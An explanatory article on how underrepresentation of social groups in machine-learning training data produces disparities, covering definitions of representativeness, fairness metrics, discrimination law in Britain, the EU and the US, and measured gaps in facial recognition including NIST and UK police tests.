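# Representation of social groups in machine-learning training data, and monitoring for new grounds of discrimination

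## What do representation, disparity and grounds of discrimination mean?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, called training data, instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and insurers to set prices. If the training data include few people from some social group, or record that group badly, the rule may work worse for its members. A system can also disadvantage people for reasons that no anti-discrimination law mentions. The vocabulary for both problems comes partly from statistics and partly from law, and some of the most common terms, especially "representative", have several conflicting meanings.

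### How a system learns a rule

A bank, for example, might want to predict who will repay a loan. Each training example pairs what the bank knew about a past borrower (income, debts, years in the job) with a label, which is the outcome the bank later recorded (repaid or not). A training procedure adjusts a rule until its predictions fit those labels as closely as possible. The bank then applies the rule to new applicants, whose outcomes are not yet known. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes this prediction as Ŷ = f(X), where X is the person's known features and f is the learned rule. The bank uses the prediction to make a decision, in the simplest case by approving everyone whose score is above one fixed threshold.

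All of this assumes that the new applicants resemble the people in the examples, which is why people ask for representative training data.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Statisticians have argued about what "representative" means since the 1890s. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) follow the argument into present-day computer science, where they find writers using the word for a dataset whose group shares match the population, for one with enough examples of every relevant group to predict accurately, and for one with equal numbers from each group. These definitions can require different datasets.

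Suppose a town is 90 percent group A, 8 percent group B and 2 percent group C, and a lender can afford to collect 1,000 records. Suppose also that its engineers think they need at least 200 records each from B and C, and 500 from A, whose members work in a much wider range of jobs. (The minimums are invented. Real ones depend on the task.)

| Meaning of "representative" | Group A | Group B | Group C |
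|---|---|---|---|
| Shares match the population | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Enough examples of every group | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Equal numbers per group | 334 | 333 | 333 |

The proportional dataset has only 20 people from group C. If half of them repaid, the lender has ten good borrowers on whom to test its rule, and one mistake changes the measured result by ten percentage points. The equal dataset fixes this problem but leaves A well short of its 500. It also distorts the overall repayment rate. If 80 percent of A repay, 60 percent of B and 50 percent of C, the town's true rate is about 78 percent, but the rate in the equal dataset is 63 percent. Analysts can correct this by weighting the records if they know the true shares.

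Paying for more data solves part of the problem. With 100,000 records, a proportional sample includes 2,000 people from group C, which removes the conflict between matching population shares and having enough examples. The conflict returns when the population is divided more finely. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) crossed two sexes, nine race categories and three age bands to get 54 groups. If 1,000 records were split equally among these groups, each would have 18 or 19.

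Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also measured how the choice affects a model's error and the disparity in its predictions. From census records of 195,665 Californians, they drew training samples of 31,306 people and fitted models that predict income. One sample was a miniature of the population. Another aimed at coverage, favouring people with unusual combinations of characteristics, whatever their share of the population. The model trained on the miniature was almost exactly as accurate overall as one trained on the full training data, which was five times larger. The coverage sample led to about 5 percent more error (a mean squared error of 0.832 against 0.792). But it reduced a measure of the disparity in predicted income between White residents and Native Americans by about a third, from 0.240 to 0.164. White residents made up 62.2 percent of the data and Native Americans 0.9 percent.

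The one-third figure needs careful interpretation because the measure compares predictions with each other, not with actual incomes. A less accurate model could therefore shrink the disparity without serving Native Americans any better. A second measure, which takes actual income into account, also improved, though its values were tiny for every sample. A different method of sampling for coverage lost less accuracy but reduced disparity less, so the trade-off between the two depends a good deal on the method.

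Equal numbers also do not guarantee equal results. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) treats equal group sizes and equal exposure to estimation error as "distinct objectives", because one shared rule is fitted to everyone's data. In its model, if the features of two groups vary in the same way, a shortage of data adds the same error for both groups on average, however unequal their numbers. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), removing a disadvantaged group's records from the training data barely changed the gap between groups. Establishing how a system treats people therefore requires measuring its results.

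### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, either in the errors a system makes about them or in the decisions they receive. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 loan applicants. We assume we know whether each applicant would have repaid, including those the lender refused.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 120 |
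| Would repay, and approved | 540 | 84 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 60 | 16 |
| All approved | 600 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants in a group who get the loan. It is 75 percent in group A (600 of 800) and 50 percent in group B (100 of 200). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists five names for the requirement that groups have equal selection rates, the most common being "statistical parity" and "demographic parity".

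The false negative rate is the share of good borrowers whom the system wrongly turns down. It is 10 percent in group A (60 of 600) and 30 percent in group B (36 of 120). The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the system approves, so it is 90 percent in A and 70 percent in B. The true positive rate gap is therefore 20 percentage points. Researchers call a gap of zero "equal opportunity".

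The choice of measure matters. A perfect system would approve exactly the people who would repay, 75 percent of A and 60 percent of B. Its true positive rates would be equal, but its selection rates would differ by 15 percentage points. Equalizing selection rates in that town would require approving some people who would default or refusing some who would repay. Whether that is right depends on why a smaller share of B can repay.

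Real systems run into the same conflict. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020) reprints counts of its results. Among defendants rated high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, so the rating was roughly equally accurate for both groups. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants high risk (45 percent) but only 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Both sets of figures are correct, and the tool's defenders can cite the first while its critics cite the second. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2017 that no risk score can satisfy both kinds of fairness at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

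A gap can also arise by chance when a group is small. Suppose a lender gives every applicant the same 75 percent chance of approval, and ten people from one group apply. About one time in thirteen, five or fewer of them will get a loan, and the group's selection rate will look like group B's above. With 200 applicants, a rate that low would almost never happen by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to fixed cut-offs because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. An example is the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of that of the group with the highest rate as a warning sign. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and are sometimes inconclusive because there is too little data.

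### From disparity to discrimination

A gap between groups may be lawful even when it is large and certain. Discrimination is a legal concept, and Leavy and colleagues would like data regulation to build on it rather than on "bias", a term that suggests someone could collect unbiased data.

Protected grounds are the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. In Britain the *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Income and postcode are not among them. The Act also has a section on direct discrimination because of two characteristics combined, but it was still not in force in April 2026. That section might help an older woman whose employer treats her worse than both older men and younger women. The EU's Charter of Fundamental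 Rights is more open. Its text, given on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* page, prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, disability and a dozen or so others, which leaves room for grounds that nobody has yet named.

Discrimination on a protected ground takes two main forms. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines both. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of their racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Indirect discrimination can occur without any intent to harm. Acas,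 the public body that advises British employers and workers, describes it as a rule that is the same for everyone but has a worse effect on some.

Suppose group B in the loan table is an ethnic minority. A system that lowered applicants' scores for belonging to B would discriminate directly. More likely, it lowers the scores of people who have moved house recently, and members of B move more often. Features like this, which carry information about a protected ground, are called proxies. A refused applicant could cite the 75 and 50 percent approval rates in court, since the directive permits national rules that allow statistics as evidence. If those facts are enough for the court to presume discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. The lender might succeed, because avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. But the practice is hard to call necessary if address history hardly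 improves the predictions, or if another feature would predict as well with a smaller gap.

A disparity is evidence of discrimination, but whether it is unlawful depends on the ground, the cause and the justification. The absence of a disparity doesn't rule out discrimination. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out in the totals even though the system applies different logic to individuals depending on their group.

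Accurate data do not by themselves justify treating groups differently. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two thirds of the standard benefit, citing census figures that showed higher mortality. Campaigners replied that figures from a population only just out of slavery could not represent its future. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were correct. Several Northern states passed laws against the practice.

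In the United States, the counterpart of indirect discrimination is "disparate impact", and its status is disputed. In April 2025, an order by President Trump restricted its use by federal agencies, which had previously relied on it in cases that included software. In 2024, for example, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported a job applicant's suit against Workday over AI-based hiring software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Bars Disparate Impact Use From EEOC, DOJ Bias Cases*. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the commission's rules are unconstitutional where they allow liability for disparate effects alone, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). The opinion does not bind courts, and as the National Law Review points out, it does not change Title VII, the federal statute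 on employment discrimination. Employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII and under state and local law.

### Why representation and monitoring go together

A team can plan representation only for groups it thought of before training. Someone has to choose those groups, and the choice reflects what that person thinks matters. Chasalow and Levy's cautionary example is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", picked Muncie partly for its small Black population, and left Black residents' answers out of their results.

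Even a better list of groups could not include every group that a system might treat badly. For example, a lender might balance its data by sex, ethnicity and age, but its system might then begin to refuse people from a newly built district because their addresses match nothing in its records. Some scholars would call these people an algorithmic group, because they have nothing in common except a pattern in their data and the treatment that results from it. The engineers could not have listed them, since the district did not exist when they drew up the list. The lender can still find them if it keeps measuring its results and looks for clusters of bad ones, but it will probably miss them if it compares only men with women and one ethnic group with another.

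An audit, an examination at one point in time, would also have missed them if it took place before the first residents moved in. Monitoring repeats the measurement for as long as the system is in use, which matters because data go out of date. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand's view that the usual assumption, that future cases will resemble the training data, is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". An audit in January may be sound, but the population of applicants it describes may have changed by September.

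Monitoring can't replace representation, though, because it finds harm only after people have suffered it. It is also weakest for the smallest groups, where chance alone produces large gaps. And some harms don't appear in the lender's own records. A lender sees repayment only from the people it approved, so it can't calculate the false negative rate, which depends on how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

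## How does scarce data about a group lead to worse outcomes for it?

Training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, and a small group contributes little to that average. This alone can produce a rule that works badly for the group. Having few examples also makes whatever the system learns about the group less reliable. If the test data contains few examples from the group too, developers may not notice either problem.

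### A small group barely affects the average

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves everyone above a single cut-off. It has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and the same score indicates a different chance of repayment in each group. With a cut-off of 50, the lender misjudges 5 percent of A and 25 percent of B. With a cut-off of 60, it misjudges 25 percent of A and 5 percent of B.

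| Borrowers | Cut-off | Errors in A | Errors in B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 A, 50 B | 50 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 60 |
| 950 A, 50 B | 60 | 237.5 | 2.5 | 240 |
| 500 A, 500 B | 50 | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| 500 A, 500 B | 60 | 125 | 25 | 150 |

(Half errors occur because the counts are averages.) With 950 borrowers in group A and 50 in group B, training selects the cut-off of 50 because it gives 60 errors rather than 240. The overall error rate is then only 6 percent, although the rate in group B is 25 percent.

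With 500 borrowers from each group, both cut-offs produce 150 errors, so minimizing total errors no longer favours A. But whichever cut-off the lender uses, one group still has a 25 percent error rate, because no single cut-off suits both groups. Using 50 for A and 60 for B would give each group a 5 percent error rate, whatever their numbers. However, the lender would then approve a member of A with a score of 55 and refuse a member of B with the same score, which looks like direct discrimination if the groups are ethnic. A safer solution is to find out why the same score means different things for the two groups, and to include a feature that captures the reason when calculating everyone's score.

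Larger models have the same problem. Most of them learn through many small corrections. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses each correction as a weighted sum of the corrections that would reduce each group's own errors, where a group's weight is its share of the examples. In the lender's data, B's weight is 5 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested this on software that marks school science answers. In their data from the California Science Test, English learners (pupils still learning the language) wrote about 14 percent of the answers, but their top-scoring answers made up less than 1 percent of the total. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on roughly 1,400 answers for each of five questions. Human markers already gave top marks to a smaller share of learners than of other pupils, and the model widened that gap slightly on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6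 percentage points. They attribute this to the model treating the phrasing of high-scoring fluent speakers as a sign of knowledge.

According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a group with scarce data need not do worse if the link between features and outcomes is similar in every group. Even where the link differs, modern models are flexible enough to learn a good rule for each group. In practice they often don't, partly because developers deliberately train models to favor simple rules, and the simpler rule is usually the one that suits the majority.

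### Few examples make the rule unreliable

The lender could give each borrower from B 19 times the weight, so that the 50 count as much as the 950, but it would still have data on only 50 people from B. An average estimated from 50 people varies about 4.4 times as much from sample to sample as one estimated from 950, so a different 50 borrowers might have produced quite a different rule.

The science-test experiment suggests that new information may help more than extra weight on existing data. The model added an average of 1.19 percentage points to the gap in top marks across the five questions. This fell to 0.90 points when Wang and colleagues added 20 more real top-scoring answers from learners, but only to 1.17 when they added 20 copies of answers already in the data. The evidence is weak because the results varied a lot between runs, and on one question both additions made things worse.

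Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to separate unreliability from other causes of error. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and taking the majority vote of these models for each person. Then compare that vote with the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features. A group's error splits into three parts:

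| Part | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | How far individual models stray from the majority vote | More examples |
| Bias | How far the majority vote is from the best possible prediction | A kind of model that can fit the group better |
| Noise | The error that remains even with the best possible prediction | Recording new features |

"Bias" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with prejudice. If N, B and V are the three parts, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for two groups, the gap between the groups is

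gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The differences can cancel. A group with few examples might have high variance but low noise, and end up no worse off than the majority. (For yes-or-no predictions the parts also carry weights. Where the majority vote is wrong, straying from it gives the right answer, so variance there reduces the error.)

More data of the same kind reduces variance but not noise. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes noise as traditionally "irreducible", a property of how people collect the data rather than how the model learns. Chen and colleagues are a bit more hopeful because they attribute noise to unrecorded information. If seasonal work is common in group B and the lender doesn't know which applicants do it, repayment in B will look random however many borrowers the lender studies. Recording the type of job could help. Chen and colleagues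 also prove that if noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either new information or a model with more bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance often makes the model worse for the group it had served better.

In one study, researchers estimated how much extra data would help by training a model on larger and larger samples, plotting each group's error and fitting a curve that flattens out towards a floor. The floor consists of noise plus any bias that remains in the model however much data is added. On American census data, used to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, the gap between men and women in false negatives fell by 40 percent as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curve suggests that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was concentrated among managers and executives, where the model missed 41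 percent of the high-earning women and 16 percent of the high-earning men. The difference in other occupations was much smaller. The researchers suggest that finer job categories might help for managers and executives.

Their other two tests gave different results. In predicting book ratings from review texts, the error was larger for female authors, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove the gap entirely. In predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4 percent of the patients and white patients made up 70.8 percent. So group size alone is a poor guide to which group gets the worst predictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the error that would remain with unlimited data is hard to estimate from samples of realistic size, so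 such estimates deserve some suspicion.

Later work supports the idea that variance differs between groups. A standard way to reduce variance is to average the predictions of several models, called an ensemble. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* reports that on face and medical images, ensembles help some groups more than others, and that differences in how much the models disagree about each group can explain this. A larger model can reduce bias, but in the mathematical model of *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), some differences in error between groups remain however large the model gets.

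### Dividing a collection budget

A lender that can pay for more records has to decide whose records to buy. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for this. If n is the total number of examples and n_g the number from group g, the group's expected loss (its average error, by whatever measure the developers choose) is roughly

loss_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

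The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of which groups the added data come from. The third stays the same however much data is added. The exponents p and q set how fast the first two terms shrink, and σ_g and τ_g set how large they start.

The first two terms make sense for the lender. It can use all 1,000 borrowers to learn how debt affects repayment, but only the 50 in B to learn how far B's repayment differs from A's at the same level of debt. Rolf and colleagues work out a simple case like this, in which the groups share one linear formula and differ by a constant. The own-data term is 1/n_g times the noise, which adds only 2 percent to B's error with 50 borrowers and 0.1 percent to A's with 950. So 50 examples may be plenty if the groups differ in only one simple way, but scarcity does much more damage when they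 differ in complicated ways.

The formula also implies that, to minimize average loss over the whole population with a fixed number of records, each group's share of the records should be proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. In the town from the previous section, 90 percent of people are in group A, 8 percent in B and 2 percent in C. If p is 1 and σ_g is 1 for every group, the shares of the records are proportional to the square roots of 90, 8 and 2.

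| Split of 1,000 records | A | B | C | Average own-data loss in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares match the population | 900 | 80 | 20 | 0.0030 |
| Equal numbers per group | 334 | 333 | 333 | 0.0030 |
| Split from the formula | 691 | 206 | 103 | 0.0019 |

The first two splits give the same value for this part of the loss, and the formula's split cuts it by 37 percent. C gets five times its population share, even though the calculation gives its members no special weight, because additional records have diminishing returns. Going from 20 records to 103 improves predictions for C a lot, while going from 900 to 691 hardly hurts A. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups differ only in size, the best split gives every smaller-than-average group at least its population share. A lender that cares only about overall accuracy therefore has no reason to underrepresent small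 groups in its data.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets, letting the exponents differ by group, and found that the effect of a group's own data varied. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's results depended almost entirely on its own examples, and doubling them cut the own-data term by about 30 percent. For reviews of history books, doubling the group's own examples cut that term by only about 5 percent, and the total number of reviews mattered more. The assumption that extra data never hurt also failed in some cases. For example, leaving one large study out of a collection of skin images improved the results on the other studies.

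They also tried using the formula to plan training sets. From a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, they estimated which split between genres would give the lowest loss for the worst-served genre, then drew new training sets with that split. On average, these sets gave a lower loss for the worst-served genre than sets with equal numbers or population shares, without raising overall loss. But for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 percent across ten pilot samples. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the problem than for setting quotas.

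### When a group's share matters

The size of σ_g matters most, because the split makes no difference if σ_g is zero. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) helps explain when that happens, starting from how easily a model can tell the groups apart. If the model can't tell them apart, it applies the same blend of the groups' rules to everyone, and the largest group dominates that blend. If it can, it may learn a separate rule for each group, but each rule then rests on fewer examples. A small group can therefore have worse outcomes in either case.

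Groups are much easier to tell apart in some kinds of data than in others. Jones and Glocker measured this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained to recognise a patient's sex scored 0.98 or more on chest X-rays, but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina.

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it makes its prediction. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that a group's share of the training data matters when those numbers differ between groups among people with the same true outcome. The paper proves part of this. If developers retrain only the model's last step, changing the groups' shares can't change either group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy, where ε is the difference between the groups' numbers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

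In one simple test, a model had to decide whether handwritten digits, coloured red or green, were odd or even. The share of green digits in the training data hardly affected accuracy on green digits, because colour is irrelevant to the task. But the share of digits above five strongly affected accuracy on those digits, because a model can't learn that 7 is odd from seeing 1 and 3.

Alloula and colleagues then varied each group's share of the training data for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, while keeping the total fixed. Performance was more sensitive to a group's share when the model represented that group with more distinct numbers. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance on it predicted this sensitivity. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race changed little, while balancing by the type of X-ray view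 or procedure raised average accuracy by two or three percentage points. A model can easily read sex from a chest X-ray, but one trained to find disease may make little use of that information, which could explain why balancing by sex changed little.

These results call for caution because the effects were often modest and the groups were coarse. Alloula and colleagues note that a finding about white and non-white patients doesn't settle whether the balance among finer ethnic groups matters. They also kept the total number of records fixed, so the results don't show what happens when a developer adds records. The task itself may also be harder for some groups. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) studied such differences in difficulty together with underrepresentation in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*. According to Alloula and colleagues, the paper argues that these differences are why equal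 shares don't always give the fairest result.

### Test data can hide the failure

Developers normally set some records aside before training and use them to test the finished rule. If the training data contain few people from group B, the test data usually do too, because both come from the same dataset.

Suppose the lender sets aside 200 of its 1,000 records for testing, including 10 borrowers from B. If the true error rate for B is 25 percent, the lender should expect two or three errors among them. But about one time in four it will see at most one error and estimate B's error rate at 10 percent or less. Even an estimate of 25 percent would have the usual margin of error of about 27 points either way. Reducing that margin to 6 points would take around 200 test cases from B. Ferrara's size-adjusted tests also give the smallest disparity they could detect in a group of a given size, so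 the lender would at least know that testing ten borrowers can't show that its rule is free of disparity.

Test cases are even scarcer for combinations of characteristics. In the California data, a question with a small or medium number of answers had about 200 from English learners, and on about 60 percent of such questions, ten or fewer of those received top marks. An ordinary split would leave three or fewer of these top-scoring answers for testing. Wang and colleagues could measure the problem only because they picked five questions with around 200,000 answers each and kept the test sets large.

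A bad test also affects which system people choose. If the lender compares the two cut-offs by overall accuracy on its test data, it will pick 50 again, for the same reason as in training. Rolf and colleagues found that overall loss often stayed nearly flat across a wide range of group shares, while the losses for individual groups changed considerably. Models trained on two different datasets can therefore have similar overall loss but perform very differently for a small group. Developers have to report results for each group separately to see the difference, and they may have to collect extra test cases from small groups even if they don't change the training data.

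### Users who leave take their data with them

So far the data have stood still. Many companies retrain their systems on data from current users, and people whom a system serves badly are more likely to stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

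for each group, where the share who stay falls as the group's error rises. In the simplest version, the share who leave equals the error rate.

An app might have the error rates from the cut-off example, 5 percent for A and 25 percent for B, and gain 950 new users from A and 50 from B each round. Each group then grows until departures match arrivals. This happens at 19,000 users for A, since 5 percent of 19,000 is 950, and at 200 for B. B's share of the data therefore drops from 5 percent to about 1 percent, although B still makes up 5 percent of new users. There are now more examples from B, which reduces variance, but B has even less weight in the average.

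Hashimoto and colleagues show that the loop can start from complete equality. In their simulation, two groups began at the same size, and the system was equally and highly accurate for both. Chance made the system slightly worse for one group, a few more of its members left, and the next version suited the other group slightly better. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the first group. Under the condition they derive, a fair starting point is unstable if a small change in the groups' shares changes their errors a lot and users react strongly to errors.

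Their evidence from real people concerns autocomplete, the software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained systems on tweets with different shares of African-American and Standard American English, paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one dialect or the other, and then asked whether the workers would keep using the system. They used the answers to estimate the share of users who stay, but simulated everything that followed because running the loop with real users would have cost too much. The workers also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. So the study makes the loop plausible but did not observe it.

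As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues trained the system to minimize error on the worst-served part of the data, down to some minimum size, instead of average error. This gives more weight to examples that the system gets badly wrong, and doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete simulation, the share of African-American English users who stayed rose from 70 to 85 percent, with a slight loss for the others. The researchers call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it picks out may not be the groups with a history of discrimination. It can also give extra weight to a cluster of faulty records, as if they came from a badly served minority.

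The loop depends on people being able to leave, and pupils can't opt out of a state science test even if the software marks them harshly. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that low marks could still discourage English learners, who would then write fewer strong answers that could be used to train the next version of the software.

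## Where has this been measured, and how large are the gaps now?

Most published measurements come from outsiders testing a finished product. They can show that the product works worse for one group, but they usually can't show why, because they can't see or change the training data. To find out whether representation is the cause, researchers have to train the same kind of model repeatedly on data with different proportions of each group and compare the results. They have done this far less often, mostly with models small enough to retrain many times.

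The date of a measurement also matters, because developers replace these systems so often that many well-known results describe software that nobody sells any more. Some customers keep using the old software, as British police forces did.

### Face analysis

The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. The study used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone. The software misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but about 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women, depending on the company.

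*No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) attributes the higher error rates for darker-skinned women to a lack of female and dark-skinned faces in the training data. That is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested only the finished products. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5 and 17 percent. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier itself, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either.

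The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit for recognising who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. For its first large study of group differences, in 2019, NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False matches, where the software takes two different people for the same person, were up to about 100 times more common for people from some countries than from others. They were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces, but several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces. Chinese developers presumably had many more East Asian photographs to train on, which hints that training data matter, although the algorithms also differed in other ways.

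NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes the institute's more recent method, which compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold, the similarity score above which two photographs count as a match, so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall. It then calculates the false match rate for each group.

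The same threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes an example from NIST's 2022 report. At a threshold that produced one false match in 25,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 35 to 50, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about one in 35, or roughly 700 times as high. Grother, who leads the tests, describes broad and lasting improvements in algorithms between 2017 and 2026, and warns of the risk of using old ones. However, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in the September 2026 results.

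NIST says false matches may occur because faces are anatomically similar or because the training data has too few examples of a group. The opposite error, failing to match two photographs of the same person, depends much more on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera photographs very tall or short people at a bad angle. Better photography would help with those errors, whatever the training data.

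### The British police tests

British police compare pictures of unknown suspects, from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results.

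The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies, to search about 180,000 custody photographs. The custody photographs were split equally among Asian, Black and white people, and between men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, and the algorithm, made by Cognitec, ranked that picture first in all but three.

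Problems appeared in another 3,914 searches, where the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. The table gives the percentage of searches with a correct match, then the percentages with a false match.

| Threshold | Correct match | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
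| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. The average for Black people does not show this difference. The Home Office says the setting police use finds the right person, if present, in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's results, a success rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

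A UK parliamentary committee has repeated the campaign group Liberty's point that, at certain settings, false matches are 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for white ones (4.0% against 0.04%). The difference is real, but the ratio is unreliable because the white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as would happen if a single white volunteer had produced all the white group's false matches. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the Asian rate is less than four times the white rate, but the difference is 32 percentage points instead of 4.

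The person in the suspect's picture isn't harmed directly by a false match. The risk falls on whoever the software picks out of the database, usually someone from the same demographic group. The laboratory worked out who this would be if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 percent of the people wrongly returned as the best match, although they account for only 1 percent of the arrests. White men would be 29 percent, although they account for 69 percent of the arrests. (The test database held equal numbers from each group, so the shares in a real database would differ.)

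Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 8 percent of the people it should have found. It missed 2 percent of Asian volunteers, 9 percent of white volunteers and 13 percent of Black volunteers. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

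The software was also old. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors at all on the same volunteers at any threshold between 3052 and 3981. (Idemia scores similarity on a different scale.)

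This comparison shows that large gaps in false matches are not an unavoidable result of some groups' faces being more alike. But we can't tell from it what made the difference, because the two algorithms differ in age, design and, most likely, training data. A perfect score also means the test was too easy to reveal any remaining gap. When the laboratory raised the threshold until errors appeared, the algorithm found 95 percent of Black men and 90 percent of Black women. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, unlike many pictures from street cameras, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If one Black woman in 25 were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would include no such women about one time in twelve.

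The Home Office planned operational tests of the new algorithm for early 2026, and its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results promised monitoring once the algorithm is in use. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. Some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead to check, not evidence. The parliamentary committee has asked the government whether forces outside the pilot are still using the old algorithm.

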